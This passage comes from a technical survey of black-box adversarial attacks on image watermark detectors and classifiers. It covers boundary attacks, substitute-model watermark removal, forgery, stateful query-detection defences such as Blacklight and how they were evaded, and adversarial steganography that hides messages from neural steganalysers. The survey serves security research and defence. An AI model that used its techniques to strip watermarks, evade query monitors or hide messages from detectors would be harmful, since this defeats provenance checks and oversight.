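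A rough calculation shows how much random probes help. Suppose an image has 4,096 pixels and the boundary is locally flat. The cosine of the angle between an estimate and the true direction is 1 when the estimate is perfect. A random guess typically has a cosine of about 0.01, and 100 random probes raise this to about 0.12. The estimate is still poor, but its cosine is about ten times that of a guess, and it takes about one four-hundredth as many queries as testing every pixel by bisection.

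Later rounds need better estimates because the image is closer to its best position. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), HopSkipJump increases the number of probes in proportion to the square root of the round number, and its step size is the current distance from the original divided by that square root. An attacker who sends 100 probes in the first round therefore sends 500 in the 25th, and about 8,600 over all 25 rounds. The bisections add relatively few queries. In *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack against several defended MNIST classifiers when both had the same number of queries.

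Maho and colleagues questioned whether estimating the gradient's direction is worthwhile. HopSkipJump's best image doesn't improve while the attack is probing, so a graph of distortion against queries shows long flat stretches. Earlier papers plotted distortion against rounds, which hid these stretches. Maho and colleagues' attack, SurFree, uses no queries to estimate a gradient.

In SurFree, the attacker draws a line from the original image to the current boundary point and picks a random direction at right angles to it. In the plane these define, a nearly flat boundary looks like a straight line, and its closest point to the original image is the foot of the perpendicular from that image. Because an angle in a semicircle is always a right angle, this foot must lie on the circle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. The attacker doesn't know how the boundary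 is tilted, but can search along the circle by bisection. If the tilt is 20 degrees, the distance to the original shrinks by 6%. The attacker then repeats the search with a new random direction.

Maho and colleagues tested SurFree on 350 photographs and ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Within 500 queries, SurFree found an adversarial image within an L2 distance of 10 of the original for 44% of the photographs, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump. With 2,000 queries, the figures were 73% and 40%. For images of this size, a distance of 10 corresponds to a PSNR of about 32 dB, which a watermark designer would consider poor quality.

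With more queries, estimating the direction became worthwhile again. After 10,000 queries, QEBA, an attack that estimates the gradient using only low-frequency changes, reached a mean distance of 2.09, or about 45 dB. SurFree reached 2.72 and HopSkipJump 3.48. An attacker with few queries should therefore keep trying new directions, while one with many can use some to estimate the direction.

Restricting the search also helps. When Maho and colleagues let SurFree change pixels freely, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 17.2. It fell to 10.2 when they limited the attack to half of the frequency components that JPEG compression uses and made the changes stronger where the image has more detail. Watermarking researchers had long hidden their marks in detailed areas too. However, the closest adversarial example may lie outside the restricted space, so the attack can improve faster at first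 but end with a worse result.

*CGBA* (2023) combines the two ideas. It searches along a semicircle, as SurFree does, but unlike SurFree it first estimates the boundary's direction and uses that to choose the plane, as *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains. The search finds a closer boundary point regardless of how the boundary curves. A variant, CGBA-H, suits targeted attacks, where the boundary tends to be more curved.

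| Attack | What the attacker estimates | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Blind Newton (2006) | The effect of every pixel at the boundary | About 41,000 per gradient for 64 by 64 pixels |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Nothing; takes random steps | About 1 million per image |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | The boundary's direction, from random probes | Tens of thousands per image |
| GeoDA (2020) | The same, treating the boundary as flat | A few thousand per image |
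| SurFree (2020) | No direction; searches random planes | Several hundred to 1,000 per image |
| CGBA (2023) | The boundary's direction, to choose a plane | 2,000 per image in a 2026 watermark test |

The table shows only orders of magnitude, because researchers used different images and stopped at different levels of distortion. The numbers may also fall further. In *WP 2*, a progress report from the multimedia-security project COMPROMIS, Audigier, Bas and colleagues (2026) warn that it may be possible to improve existing black-box attacks, so nobody knows how large the threat is. Their project is studying optimisation methods that could greatly reduce the number of queries, and is preparing work that links adversarial examples with watermarking.

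### Training a substitute

An attacker can avoid most of this querying by using a substitute model. Quiring and colleagues tried this against Broken Arrows in the first of their three case studies. The version they attacked has 30 secret patterns in a secret 256-dimensional space and puts its mark in the image's high-frequency coefficients, which describe fine detail.

They trained a neural network to tell marked images from unmarked ones, giving it only the high-frequency coefficients. The training set contained 40,000 grey-scale images of 96 by 96 pixels, half of them marked with the same key. The best network was small, with three hidden layers of 120, 30 and 5 units. Unlike the real detector, it returned a continuous score, so the attacker could compute a gradient.

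The attack then looked for a change t to the marked image's coefficients z̃ by solving

minimise c · ‖z̃ + t‖ + F̂(z̃ + t)

where F̂ is the network's score for the presence of a mark and c is a weight. The first term measures how much fine detail remains in the image, and not how far the image has moved, so it favours smoothing. The attacker follows the gradient until the network is confident that the mark has gone, and only then asks the real detector. If the detector still finds the mark, the attacker continues.

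Quiring and colleagues attacked 250 marked images from a different collection and removed the mark from every one. The mean PSNR against the unmarked originals was 39.38 dB, with a standard deviation of 5.92 dB. For comparison, they added random noise to the coefficients until the picture was worse than the one from the network-based attack. The noise removed the mark far less often, so the network had learned something about the pattern.

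The attacker in this experiment had considerable advantages. Quiring and colleagues assumed the attacker knew that the mark lies in the high frequencies, which they consider a usual assumption in watermarking. They also gave the attacker thousands of marked images and their unmarked originals, though someone who already has the originals does not need to remove the marks from those images. They suggest that the attacker could get such pairs through access to the detector, but a detector only labels images and cannot turn a marked image back into its original.

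The reported figures also come from the best combination of settings. The search often got stuck, leaving the mark in place or spoiling the picture more than necessary, and the attack needed careful tuning to avoid this. Attacks that Westfeld and Bas had designed by hand for Broken Arrows gave better image quality, but the substitute works without anyone analysing the scheme first.

Later in 2018, Quiring and Rieck, in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, removed the least realistic assumption by training the network on 13,050 marked images and 13,050 unmarked images of other scenes, all 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker still needs many images marked with one key, but these could come from a leak or an owner who publishes marked pictures. The attack again used only the high-frequency coefficients.

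The new network was a mediocre detector, classifying 86.82% of images correctly in one test collection and 75.45% in another with more detailed pictures. To check that it hadn't just learned to associate noise with a mark, Quiring and Rieck used a different key to mark the test images that had been unmarked. The accuracy did not change, so the network was responding to the particular key.

Even so, the attack removed the mark from all 225 images chosen from each collection. The mean PSNR was 38.79 dB for the first collection and 35.60 dB for the second. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's 39.38 dB, because the follow-up compared the attacked image with the marked one, whereas the earlier study compared it with the unmarked original. Perfect removal would give an infinite PSNR on the earlier measure but only 43 dB on the later one, because that was the PSNR between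 the marked image and the original. The attack changed the images about 1.6 times as much as the watermark had in the first collection, and about 2.3 times as much in the second.

Quiring and Rieck this time used a noise-smoothing filter as the baseline. It also removed every mark, but it destroyed much more of the pictures' detail. The attack's advantage here was therefore better picture quality at the same success rate, whereas its advantage over random noise in the earlier comparison was a higher success rate.

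A substitute network that is wrong a quarter of the time can still guide the attack, because the attacker needs only a roughly correct direction and can go further than needed to fool it. Quiring and Rieck point out that ordinary adversarial examples often exploit a neural network's weak spots, but here a weak spot in the substitute is useless unless the real detector shares it. They therefore continued until the substitute classified the image as unmarked with high confidence, and then checked the result with the real detector. Because the search runs on the attacker's own computer, it also avoids defences that detect bisection near the boundary.

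### Old and new watermarks under attack

Broken Arrows was ten years old when Quiring and colleagues attacked it. Even so, in Gesny and Giboulot's 2026 comparison, it withstood white-box attacks much better than Video Seal and TrustMark, two newer, learned schemes.

Gesny and Giboulot then limited the attacker to yes-or-no answers. They used CGBA with 2,000 queries per image, on photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each round took about 10 queries to find the boundary and only 2 to estimate its direction, which allowed roughly 170 rounds. The two newer schemes were again far weaker than Broken Arrows. To erase every mark, the attacker had to make changes more than five times as large for Broken Arrows as for the newer schemes, which lowered the PSNR by nearly 15 dB more.

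The size of this gap surprised them, because CGBA works best on locally linear detectors, and Broken Arrows is one. They found that the first boundary points were further away for Broken Arrows than for Video Seal, and theory predicts slow progress after a bad start. They suggest that the shape of a neural network's boundary makes it easier to find a good starting point.

The restricted search may also have contributed. To save queries, they let CGBA change only the lowest 1.25% of frequencies, but their version of Broken Arrows embeds its mark in middle frequencies. An attack confined to the lowest frequencies can hardly move the image in the direction that would weaken such a mark. A test with a wider range of frequencies would show how much of the 15 dB comes from the watermark's design. The white-box result doesn't depend on this choice, so it is stronger evidence that the newer schemes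 are vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes.

The newer schemes' disadvantage mostly disappeared when the attacker had no access to the detector. Gesny and Giboulot tested ordinary processing and regeneration of the images with neural networks. All three watermarks survived until the PSNR fell to 30 dB or below, equivalent to changing a typical pixel value by about eight levels. Among the ordinary operations, only JPEG compression at the extreme quality setting of 5 had any effect, and only TrustMark failed. Video Seal was the most robust overall, by a small margin. Passing the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, did more damage to Broken Arrows because it removes the middle frequencies.

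They also tested two attacks that use a substitute for the detector. The first follows the gradient of a model that rates images. It was the more effective of the two against TrustMark but had no effect on Broken Arrows. The second repeatedly rebuilds parts of the image with an autoencoder and uses the PSNR to decide when to stop. Broken Arrows was the safest when the attacker kept the PSNR above 35 dB, but Video Seal was safer against attackers who accepted more distortion.

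These results favour the older design for deciding whether a mark is present, which is the task Gesny and Giboulot tested. The newer schemes can also carry messages of 100 or more bits, and their designers optimised them for that. The comparison left out cropping, rotation and other geometric changes.

### Why forgery is harder than removal

In *VideoMarkBench*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested both watermark removal and forgery on video. They used four watermarking methods to mark videos from three generators. A detector for a 96-bit mark reported a match if at least 67 bits were correct, which should happen by chance in fewer than one unmarked video in 10,000. Before any attack, the methods made almost no errors.

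White-box attacks broke all three methods that Jiang and colleagues could test (REVMark, StegaStamp and Video Seal). The fourth, VideoShield, needed too much memory. Small changes made the detectors miss every marked video and report a mark in every unmarked one. Forgery took even smaller changes than removal. The researchers attribute this to training, because designers train the networks to withstand removal but largely ignore forgery.

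With black-box access, forging marks became harder than removing them. Attackers with enough queries could remove marks, but they mostly failed to forge them. One attack used the detector's score and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 of its range, or about 13 levels out of 255. It had forged almost no marks after 1,000 queries. The other attack used only yes-or-no answers. To forge a mark on StegaStamp or Video Seal, it had to change some pixel values by their entire range. On REVMark, the largest change was 0.6 of the range, which is still enough to ruin the picture.

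Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the two regions. The unmarked region is probably far larger than the marked one, so damaging a marked video is likely to move it there. The starting point matters for the same reason. For removal, the attacker can add noise until the mark disappears, which gives a starting point fairly close to the target. Video Seal was the easiest to attack this way because it tolerates noise poorly. Removal also improved fastest during the first 100 queries.

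A forger has to start from a video that already carries the mark. Jiang and colleagues used an unrelated marked video, which is far from the target. The attack could not turn this video into a good copy of the target without losing the mark. Starting from a marked version of the target would solve the problem, but an attacker who could produce one would already have the forgery. White-box attackers avoid this problem because they can follow the gradient from the unmarked video towards the marked region.

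The forgery result therefore applies only to particular black-box attacks on learned watermarks. An attacker who has recovered the pattern used by a linear detector, for example, can forge the mark easily. The black-box tests were also small. Jiang and colleagues used 40 videos for forgery, and by default ran the removal attacks on realistic videos from a single generator.

Ordinary operations removed some marks without any queries. Strong random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale, made the detector miss nearly every Video Seal mark. Cropping removed marks from every method except Video Seal, and heavy MPEG-4 compression caused errors in all four methods. None of these operations produced a forged mark, and the false positive rate stayed close to zero throughout.

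## Which defences work in both fields?

Most defences against query attacks can be used for both watermark detectors and classifiers, because they protect a decision boundary regardless of what it separates. Quiring and colleagues grouped them into defences that add randomness, defences that make the boundary more complicated, and defences that examine the sequence of queries. Methods for getting around these defences can be transferred between the fields just as easily. By 2018, watermarking researchers had concluded that the first two kinds only slow an attack, and had turned to the third. Machine-learning researchers followed a year later.

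### Random answers

One way to add randomness is to combine the outputs of several classifiers, each built on a random selection of features. The watermarking version takes the median score from several detectors, each of which reads a random selection of pixels. Either way, the attacker can't be sure that a particular pixel affects the answer. The defender can also answer at random whenever an image falls close to the boundary, which misleads an attacker who is bisecting to find it.

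The four-pixel detector shows why random answers give only limited protection. It reports a mark when the score is at least 1. Suppose it instead flips a coin whenever the score is between 0.9 and 1.1. Brightening one pixel by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.025, so the attacker learns nothing about that pixel from a single answer inside this band. But the attacker can submit each image ten times. All ten answers agree outside the band, but inside it they agree only about 0.2% of the time, so the attacker can find the edge of the band by bisection. That edge is parallel to the original boundary and reveals the same secret pattern, though the attack takes ten times as many queries. The smallest change that reliably removes the mark grows only from 1 to 1.2. If the detector always repeats its answer for an identical image, the attacker can submit ten slightly different copies instead.

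El Choubassi and Moulin generalised this idea in 2009 by defining the p-boundary, the surface on which a randomised detector returns "marked" with a fixed probability p. Individual outputs are random but the surface is fixed, so an attacker who averages enough outputs can use it as a surrogate for the hidden boundary. An older algorithm by Kalker can work with less averaging. It tests many directions in a circle around a boundary point and combines them according to the detector's outputs. Quiring explains that if the circle is wide enough, most of it lies outside the band where outputs are random, so the randomness hardly affects the result.

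Watermarking researchers have discussed random bands since Linnartz and van Dijk's 1998 paper. Quiring reports that Zheng and colleagues later proposed the same defence to protect classifiers against model extraction, so its known weaknesses apply there too.

### Weak tests of randomised classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tested randomised classifiers against white-box attacks. The defence in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) chooses at random between two networks, the second trained on adversarial examples made against the first. The test used PGD, adapted to average the two networks' outputs before following the gradient.

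This averaging can hide a weakness. Suppose classifier A labels a four-pixel strip "striped" when its score is at least 1, and classifier B does so when the score is at most 2. Both label a strip that scores 1.5 "striped". Lowering the score weakens A's support for that label and strengthens B's by the same amount, so the average stays constant and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. Yet lowering the score to 0.9 fools A, and therefore fools the mixture half of the time. An attacker who repeated a query and counted the labels would notice. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already noted that attacking the average may be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proved that finding the best attack is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard) when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even if every classifier is linear.

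*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) introduced ARC, an attack designed for such mixtures, and used it to break the 2020 defence. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) set out two properties that an attack on a mixture should have and found that no existing attack, including ARC, had both. According to Audigier and colleagues, attacks built for single classifiers can miss an adversarial example that exists, while attacks built for mixtures can stop at one that fools fewer classifiers than it could. The lattice climber attack found adversarial examples that both ARC and the PGD-based methods missed.

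Audigier and colleagues conclude that tests typically overestimate the robustness of randomised models. The problem is general because any randomised model is equivalent to a mixture of classifiers, possibly an infinite one. Randomness may still help in some cases. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies disagreed about whether randomised classifiers are better than deterministic ones, and work out conditions under which they are. But testing a randomised defence only against averaged PGD is inadequate.

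### More complicated boundaries

A designer can also replace a smooth boundary with a jagged one that follows the same course. If the jagged line is a fractal, with detail at every scale, no finite number of boundary points determines it exactly. Few ordinary images are close enough to the boundary to be affected, so the detector works as before.

However, the attacker doesn't need to know the boundary's exact shape, because measurements with steps larger than the jags still show which way it faces overall. Quiring reports that attackers can get past fractal boundaries by following this overall shape. In 2014, Quiring and Schöttle combined a jagged boundary with random answers, but the combination was still vulnerable to the same approach.

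Furon and Bas added a different obstacle to Broken Arrows. They cut small dents, called snake traps, into the boundary to catch attackers who wander along it at random. The Boundary Attack on classifiers moves in this way, and Quiring suggests that snake traps might hinder it, but reports no test.

### Rejecting implausible images

Many attacks begin with images that no ordinary user would submit, such as a marked picture with most of its pixels turned grey. Biggio and colleagues had used this to defend machine-learning models by combining a two-class model, which separates the classes, with a one-class model, which learns what normal inputs look like. Quiring and colleagues applied the combination to watermarking in their second case study and called it a 1½-detector.

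Their one-class model stores ordinary variations of the marked image, made for example by adding or removing noise, compressing the image, or changing its brightness and contrast. For each query x, it finds the three nearest variations z and computes

d = (1/3D) · Σ ‖z − x‖

where D is the largest possible distance between two images. If d reaches a chosen threshold, the detector answers at random. Otherwise it gives the true answer.

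Without a defence, the Blind Newton attack removed the simple linear watermark from all 50 test images. It succeeded on 6% of them with a threshold of 0.31 or 0.46, and on none at 0.23. The random answers ruined its gradient estimates, and its final pattern did not correlate with the real watermark. The detector rejected no ordinary variations at 0.23 and 0.18, but tighter thresholds caused false positives, rising from 0.14% at 0.12 to 4.47% at 0.02.

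A threshold of 0.23 is very loose. It accepts images whose pixels typically differ from a stored variation by almost 59 levels out of 255, a PSNR of about 13 dB. Any useful result of an attack would differ by far less than that, so the defence works only by blocking the attacker's early search for the boundary. An attacker who reached the boundary through milder damage might never trigger it. For example, the random noise that erased Video Seal marks in *VideoMarkBench* would still count as normal at 0.23. Whether this evasion works depends on the watermark, since a simple linear mark withstands random noise better.

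The case study did not include an attacker who knew about the one-class model, and its false positive rates cover only variations of the 50 protected images. An unrelated photograph could easily fall outside the normal region and get a random answer, so the design is better suited to an owner who checks copies of known images than to a public service that accepts any picture.

### Counting queries near the boundary

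The third family of defences looks for suspicious behaviour without changing the boundary. Alongside the detector g, a second function m examines the current query and those before it. If m finds signs of an attack, the system blocks the user or returns misleading answers. Watermarking researchers had developed several versions by 2018. One looked for queries along a straight line, which suggest bisection. Another looked for near-duplicates using locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar images the same short code. A third counted queries inside a narrow margin around the boundary, where an attacker has to send queries but an ordinary user seldom does.

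In their third case study, Quiring and colleagues adapted margin counting to machine learning to stop attackers from stealing decision trees. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, for example whether a petal is longer than a certain length, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Each leaf corresponds to a box in feature space. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed how to copy such trees from an online service that returned a confidence score with each label. The score reveals which leaf a query reached. The attacker varies one feature at a time, bisecting to find the edges of the box, and explores any new boxes found along the way.

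The defence adds a margin along the edges of every box, whose width depends on how the data are distributed. For each leaf, it computes the ratio of queries inside the margin to those outside, and it reports an attack when the average ratio over all leaves exceeds 0.3. Quiring and colleagues trained trees on half of each of five data sets and used the other half as queries from an honest user. The ratio for these honest queries never rose above 0.2.

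The table gives the share of leaves the attacker copied, averaged over five runs. In the last three columns, the attacker hid each real query among 40 cover queries, which were either random or based on a leaked part of the training data.

| Data set | Leaves in the tree | Defence, no cover | Random cover | Cover from 10% of the data | Cover from 30% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 9% | 100% | 76% | 94% |
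| Carseats | 13.2 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 97% |
| College | 18.8 | 10% | 8% | 29% | 85% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 20% | 48% | 46% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 11% | 11% | 43% | 100% |

Without the defence, the attack copied every tree completely, using between 108 queries for Iris and 9,615 for Wine Quality. Blocking stopped the attack after it had copied 9% to 20% of the leaves. Returning random answers worked equally well. The attacker kept finding edges that did not exist and had made no further progress when the researchers ended the attack after a million queries.

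Random cover queries let the attacker recover the whole Iris tree, which has four or five leaves, but only 8% to 48% of each of the other trees. They didn't help on College and Wine Quality, where the defence stopped the attacker after about 220 and 910 real queries respectively (the totals divided by 41), slightly earlier than without any cover. The attacker has to keep the ratio low in almost every leaf, and random values often miss small leaves. Repeating one harmless query would lower the ratio in only one leaf.

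Leaked training data solve this problem because they are spread over the leaves as real queries would be. With half of the data and 40 cover queries for each real one, the attacker copied all five trees completely. With the same data but only one cover query for each real one, the attacker copied at most 30% of the leaves, so the defence still forced the attacker to send more queries. Someone with half of the training data could probably train a similar tree without stealing anything, so the results for 10% of the data are more informative. With that amount, the attacker copied between 29% and 76% of the leaves.

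The case study assumed that all queries came from one user. The defence blocked the plain attack after 38 queries on Iris and 978 on Wine Quality, and the complete attacks needed about three to ten times as many. If an attacker could open a new account after each block and continue, three to ten accounts would have been enough.

### From margins to similar queries

*Forgotten Siblings* noted that nobody had yet examined stateful defences in adversarial machine learning. Quiring's thesis names *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* as the first paper to examine them. Its defence looks for similar queries, whether or not they are close to the boundary. A neural network turns each image into a short vector so that similar-looking images get similar vectors. The system compares each new vector with the 50 nearest ones from the same account and bans the account if the average distance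 is too small.

*Blacklight* (2020) replaced this network with fingerprints. It rounds pixel values to coarse steps so that small changes disappear, cuts the image into short overlapping windows, and computes a short code, called a hash, for each window. It keeps 50 hashes per image and rejects a query if at least half of them match those of an earlier query. Locality-sensitive hashing had served the same purpose in watermarking in 2005.

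Blacklight compares queries from all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. It often detected attacks after a handful of queries. In simulations where attackers knew the exact gradient at every step, it caught all of those imitating Carlini and Wagner's attack and 81% of those imitating PGD. Its designers considered it highly robust to attackers who adapt.

A defence called Boundary Detection is a closer descendant of margin counting. A neural network's boundary is hard to locate, but an image is probably near it when the two highest class scores are almost equal. Boundary Detection flags accounts that send many such images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, object that by then the attacker is already close to success and can switch to another account or to a substitute model.

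### Turning the defence into an oracle

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, broke Blacklight and three similar defences. They first confirmed that Blacklight stopped all six standard attacks they tried, on three image collections. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query did not help the attacker much either, because changes large enough to avoid detection also spoiled the attack's measurements.

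Their own method uses the information that every rejection gives the attacker. The attacker sends batches of noisy copies of an image and bisects to find the smallest amount of noise that mostly avoids rejection. The attack then uses noise of that size in place of its usual tiny probes, and when the system still rejects a query, the attacker draws another. The attacker adapts step sizes and the search along a line in the same way. In effect, the defence has its own decision boundary between accepted and rejected queries, and the attacker finds it the way watermark attackers find a detector's boundary.

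On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this raised the success rate against Blacklight from 0% to between 81% and 99%, depending on the attack. SurFree averaged 145 queries per successful attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, SurFree succeeded for 93% of images with about 1,000 queries, while HopSkipJump succeeded for 50% with about 28,000. Each figure comes from 100 images.

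Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its matching threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false positive rate on about a million small images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. When Blacklight was combined with a second defence, attacks still succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. Returning random labels instead of rejections would tell the attacker less, but a user who submitted the same image twice could then get a wrong label.

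The defences made attacks only slightly more expensive. Online services charged about $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so Feng and colleagues estimated that the defences added from less than $1 to $18 to the cost of each adversarial example.

They also tested the per-account defence from 2019. The attacker didn't need to avoid detection and could change accounts after each ban. SurFree needed three accounts on average and HopSkipJump 21, and both had a 100% success rate. The defence compares each query with 50 others, so an attacker can make roughly 50 queries from every new account without risking a ban. Lowering that number would ban many more honest users.

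### Newer defences and attacks

Comparing queries one by one has a second weakness: it can flag honest users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, and proposes analysing the history of queries as a whole. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 consecutive stills from fixed cameras, and it flagged all 100 in one test setting and 96 in the other. Its low false positive rate in the earlier test was measured on unrelated images, so it is little guide to how Blacklight would perform on a service that analyses camera footage.

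Lee and colleagues also found a simple way to evade Blacklight with hardly any probing. Blacklight hashes windows of rounded pixel values and looks for exact matches between the hashes. The attacker changes one randomly chosen value in every window by a full rounding step, which alters nearly every hash. With windows of 50 values and rounding steps of 50 levels, the altered image has a PSNR of about 31 dB.

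Their own defence has two stages. The first also looks for matching windows, but it rounds more coarsely and with secret random offsets, so the attacker can't predict which changes will be enough. The second examines the classifier's scores over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers and the score for the original label tends to drift, whereas the scores of camera stills usually vary without a trend. The Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, separates the two. The defender can use it even if the service shows users only labels, but it needs at least 15 similar queries.

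In the test with 100 sequences of each type, this defence flagged every attack and no harmless sequence. In a harder test, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack in a stream of about 7,000 other images. The defence found nearly all of them, with average false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. It searches the whole stream, so spreading the queries over several accounts should not help an attacker much.

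Lee and colleagues then ran the method of Feng and colleagues against the first stage alone. Neither HopSkipJump nor the Boundary Attack produced an adversarial example within 50,000 queries, on 20 images from each collection. This is encouraging, but their version of the attack may have been weak, because on CIFAR-10 it also failed every time against Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded for 82% of images with HopSkipJump and 98% with the Boundary Attack. The two studies may also have defined success differently. Lee and colleagues did not test adapted versions of SurFree or the score-based attack Square, although both had needed far fewer queries in the earlier study.

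*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the model's output labels and varies its queries at random. At its official ImageNet settings, Blacklight never detected this attack, though it detected one competing attack 95% of the time and the others every time. Blacklight is therefore no longer reliable against attackers who adapt, and the 2026 defence still needs testing by people trying to break it.

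### Attacks that send few queries

Substitute models are a more basic problem for stateful defences. The attack on Broken Arrows, for example, needed the real detector only to check its results. A few such checks would not trigger a test that needs 15 similar queries, and they would barely raise a count of queries near the boundary.

The defender might still notice the attacker collecting data for the substitute. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a method of stealing models that creates each new query by slightly altering an earlier one. Stateful defences can look for such series of similar queries. But they would not find one if the attacker sent thousands of different photographs, and an attacker who trains on leaked images, as in Quiring and Rieck's follow-up experiment, sends no queries at this stage.

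Lee and colleagues note that an attacker who uses a substitute model needs training data similar to the target's and, for complicated models, a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues treat substitutes as a separate problem and suggest combining stateful defences with defences designed against substitutes. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* had proposed the same combination in 2019, because its detector could recognise only attacks that search by querying the target.

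## Can one perturbation both mislead a model and carry a message?

One perturbation can do both, and researchers have built such perturbations in three ways. In the simplest, the sender makes a classifier return a wrong class, and that class is the message. Other methods hide an ordinary message but choose the pixel changes so that a neural network trained to find hidden messages misses it. The most ambitious method uses a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that can be added to most images to fool a classifier and also let a separate decoder recover a secret picture.

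| Construction | Model that errs | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class as the message | A classifier that sender and receiver share | The same classifier |
| Message hidden from a steganalyser | The steganalyst's network | The usual steganographic key |
| Universal secret perturbation | Any classifier the sender targets | A decoder trained together with the encoder |

### The wrong class as the message

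*Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019) uses targeted attacks to encode messages. The sender and the receiver share an image classifier with N numbered classes. The sender writes the message as a number in base N, picks a photograph for each digit, and alters it with PGD until the classifier assigns it to the class with that number. The receiver runs the classifier on the photographs in order and reads off the digits. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the word "hello" became 29234652 and needed eight images. A random message of 100 characters needed 154. The attack reached the intended class in 99% of 15,400 attempts.

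Each image carries log₂ N bits regardless of its size, where N is the number of classes, so ten classes allow only 3.3 bits. On CIFAR-10 that is roughly 0.001 bits per pixel value, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 bits per pixel for other methods.

To raise the capacity, Ghamizi and colleagues designed an attack that controls the classifier's whole ranking of the k most likely classes. It follows a weighted mix of gradients that gives the most weight to the class that should come first. Ranking two of ten classes allows 90 combinations, or 6.5 bits, and ranking seven allows 604,800, or about 19 bits. But the attack becomes much harder as k grows. With k = 7 it worked on only 8 of 1,000 images, and with k = 8 on none. They also report a density of more than 10 bits per pixel for a model with 10,000 classes, but they calculated that figure from the number of images a message would need, whereas they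 measured the attack's success on a ten-class network.

In *Evasion Attack STeganography* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues presented a later version that gives each image many yes-or-no labels, each carrying one bit. To get enough labels, they removed the last layer of an ordinary classifier and treated each output of the layer before it as a label. They tried to set 410 or 1,024 labels at once in CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels.

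The attack could not set them all. When no pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its range, it set at best 58.6% of the 410 labels correctly, and on average 50.7%, where guessing would get half. Ghamizi and colleagues planned to repair the errors with a Reed–Solomon code. They estimated that m labels, of which a share s is correct, can carry (2s − 1) · m bits, which gives about 70 bits in the best case. This is too optimistic if the errors fall on individual bits at random. Information theory then sets a limit of

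m · (1 + s · log₂ s + (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s))

or about 9 bits in this case.

Larger changes carried more but damaged the pictures. When pixel values could change by their entire range, the best result rose to 86.2% of the 410 labels, but the average structural similarity to the original, which equals 1 for identical images, fell to 0.31.

Larger changes were also usually easier to detect. Ghamizi and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the altered images and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random altered image above a random clean one (0.5 is chance). With 1,024 labels and a limit of 8/255, the AUC was 0.57 for a steganalyst with unrelated sets of altered and clean images, and 0.75 for one who knew the whole embedding process. With a limit of 0.3, these rose to 0.98 and 0.97. So on small images, the perturbations that were hard to detect carried hardly any message.

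The attack had more pixels to alter in 256 by 256 photographs, where it set 74% of 1,024 labels correctly within the 8/255 limit, with a similarity of 0.998. But a steganalyst who had matching pairs of clean and altered images, and didn't know the attack's settings, reached an AUC of 0.96. The 2019 paper had reported that steganalysis did no better than guessing, but it tested only two older detectors, built for simpler ways of hiding messages.

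### Why the receiver needs the right model

The perturbation carries the message only for the network that the sender attacked, so that network's weights act as the secret key. In the 2019 experiments, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, a network with the same architecture but different parameters read 23.7% of the digits correctly, and one with a different architecture read 12.2%. None of 100 other networks read more than 37%, and more than half read less than 26%.

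These results show that the key is hard to replace, but a little of the message still leaks. The same transfer between models that helps an attacker with a substitute model also helps an eavesdropper here. Ghamizi and colleagues tested the networks one at a time, and an eavesdropper who combined the outputs of many might recover more of the message. A publicly available network, like the pretrained ones used in the 2021 experiments, would also make a poor key, because an eavesdropper could try all the popular ones.

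The choice of network also determines whether the message survives JPEG compression. With the best of the 100 networks, nearly every image kept its class at quality 90, 95% did at quality 75, and 72% did at quality 50.

### Hiding a message from a neural steganalyser

Many steganalysers, the programs that look for hidden messages, are now neural networks, and adversarial perturbations can fool them too. However, adding a perturbation to an image that already contains a message would scramble the message. The same changes therefore have to both carry the message and fool the steganalyser.

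In the four-pixel example, the message fixed which pixels had to switch between even and odd, but the sender was free to move each one up or down. In *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018) embedded a message as usual, then used a neural steganalyser's gradient to set the direction of every change so that the network would be more likely to classify the image as "cover".

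This fooled even a different type of steganalyser, which relied on hand-designed image statistics, raising its error rate to around 50%, no better than guessing. But when Ma and colleagues retrained that steganalyser on the new stego images, it detected them more easily than ordinary stego images, because pushing an image as far as possible into the network's "cover" region had moved it further from real covers.

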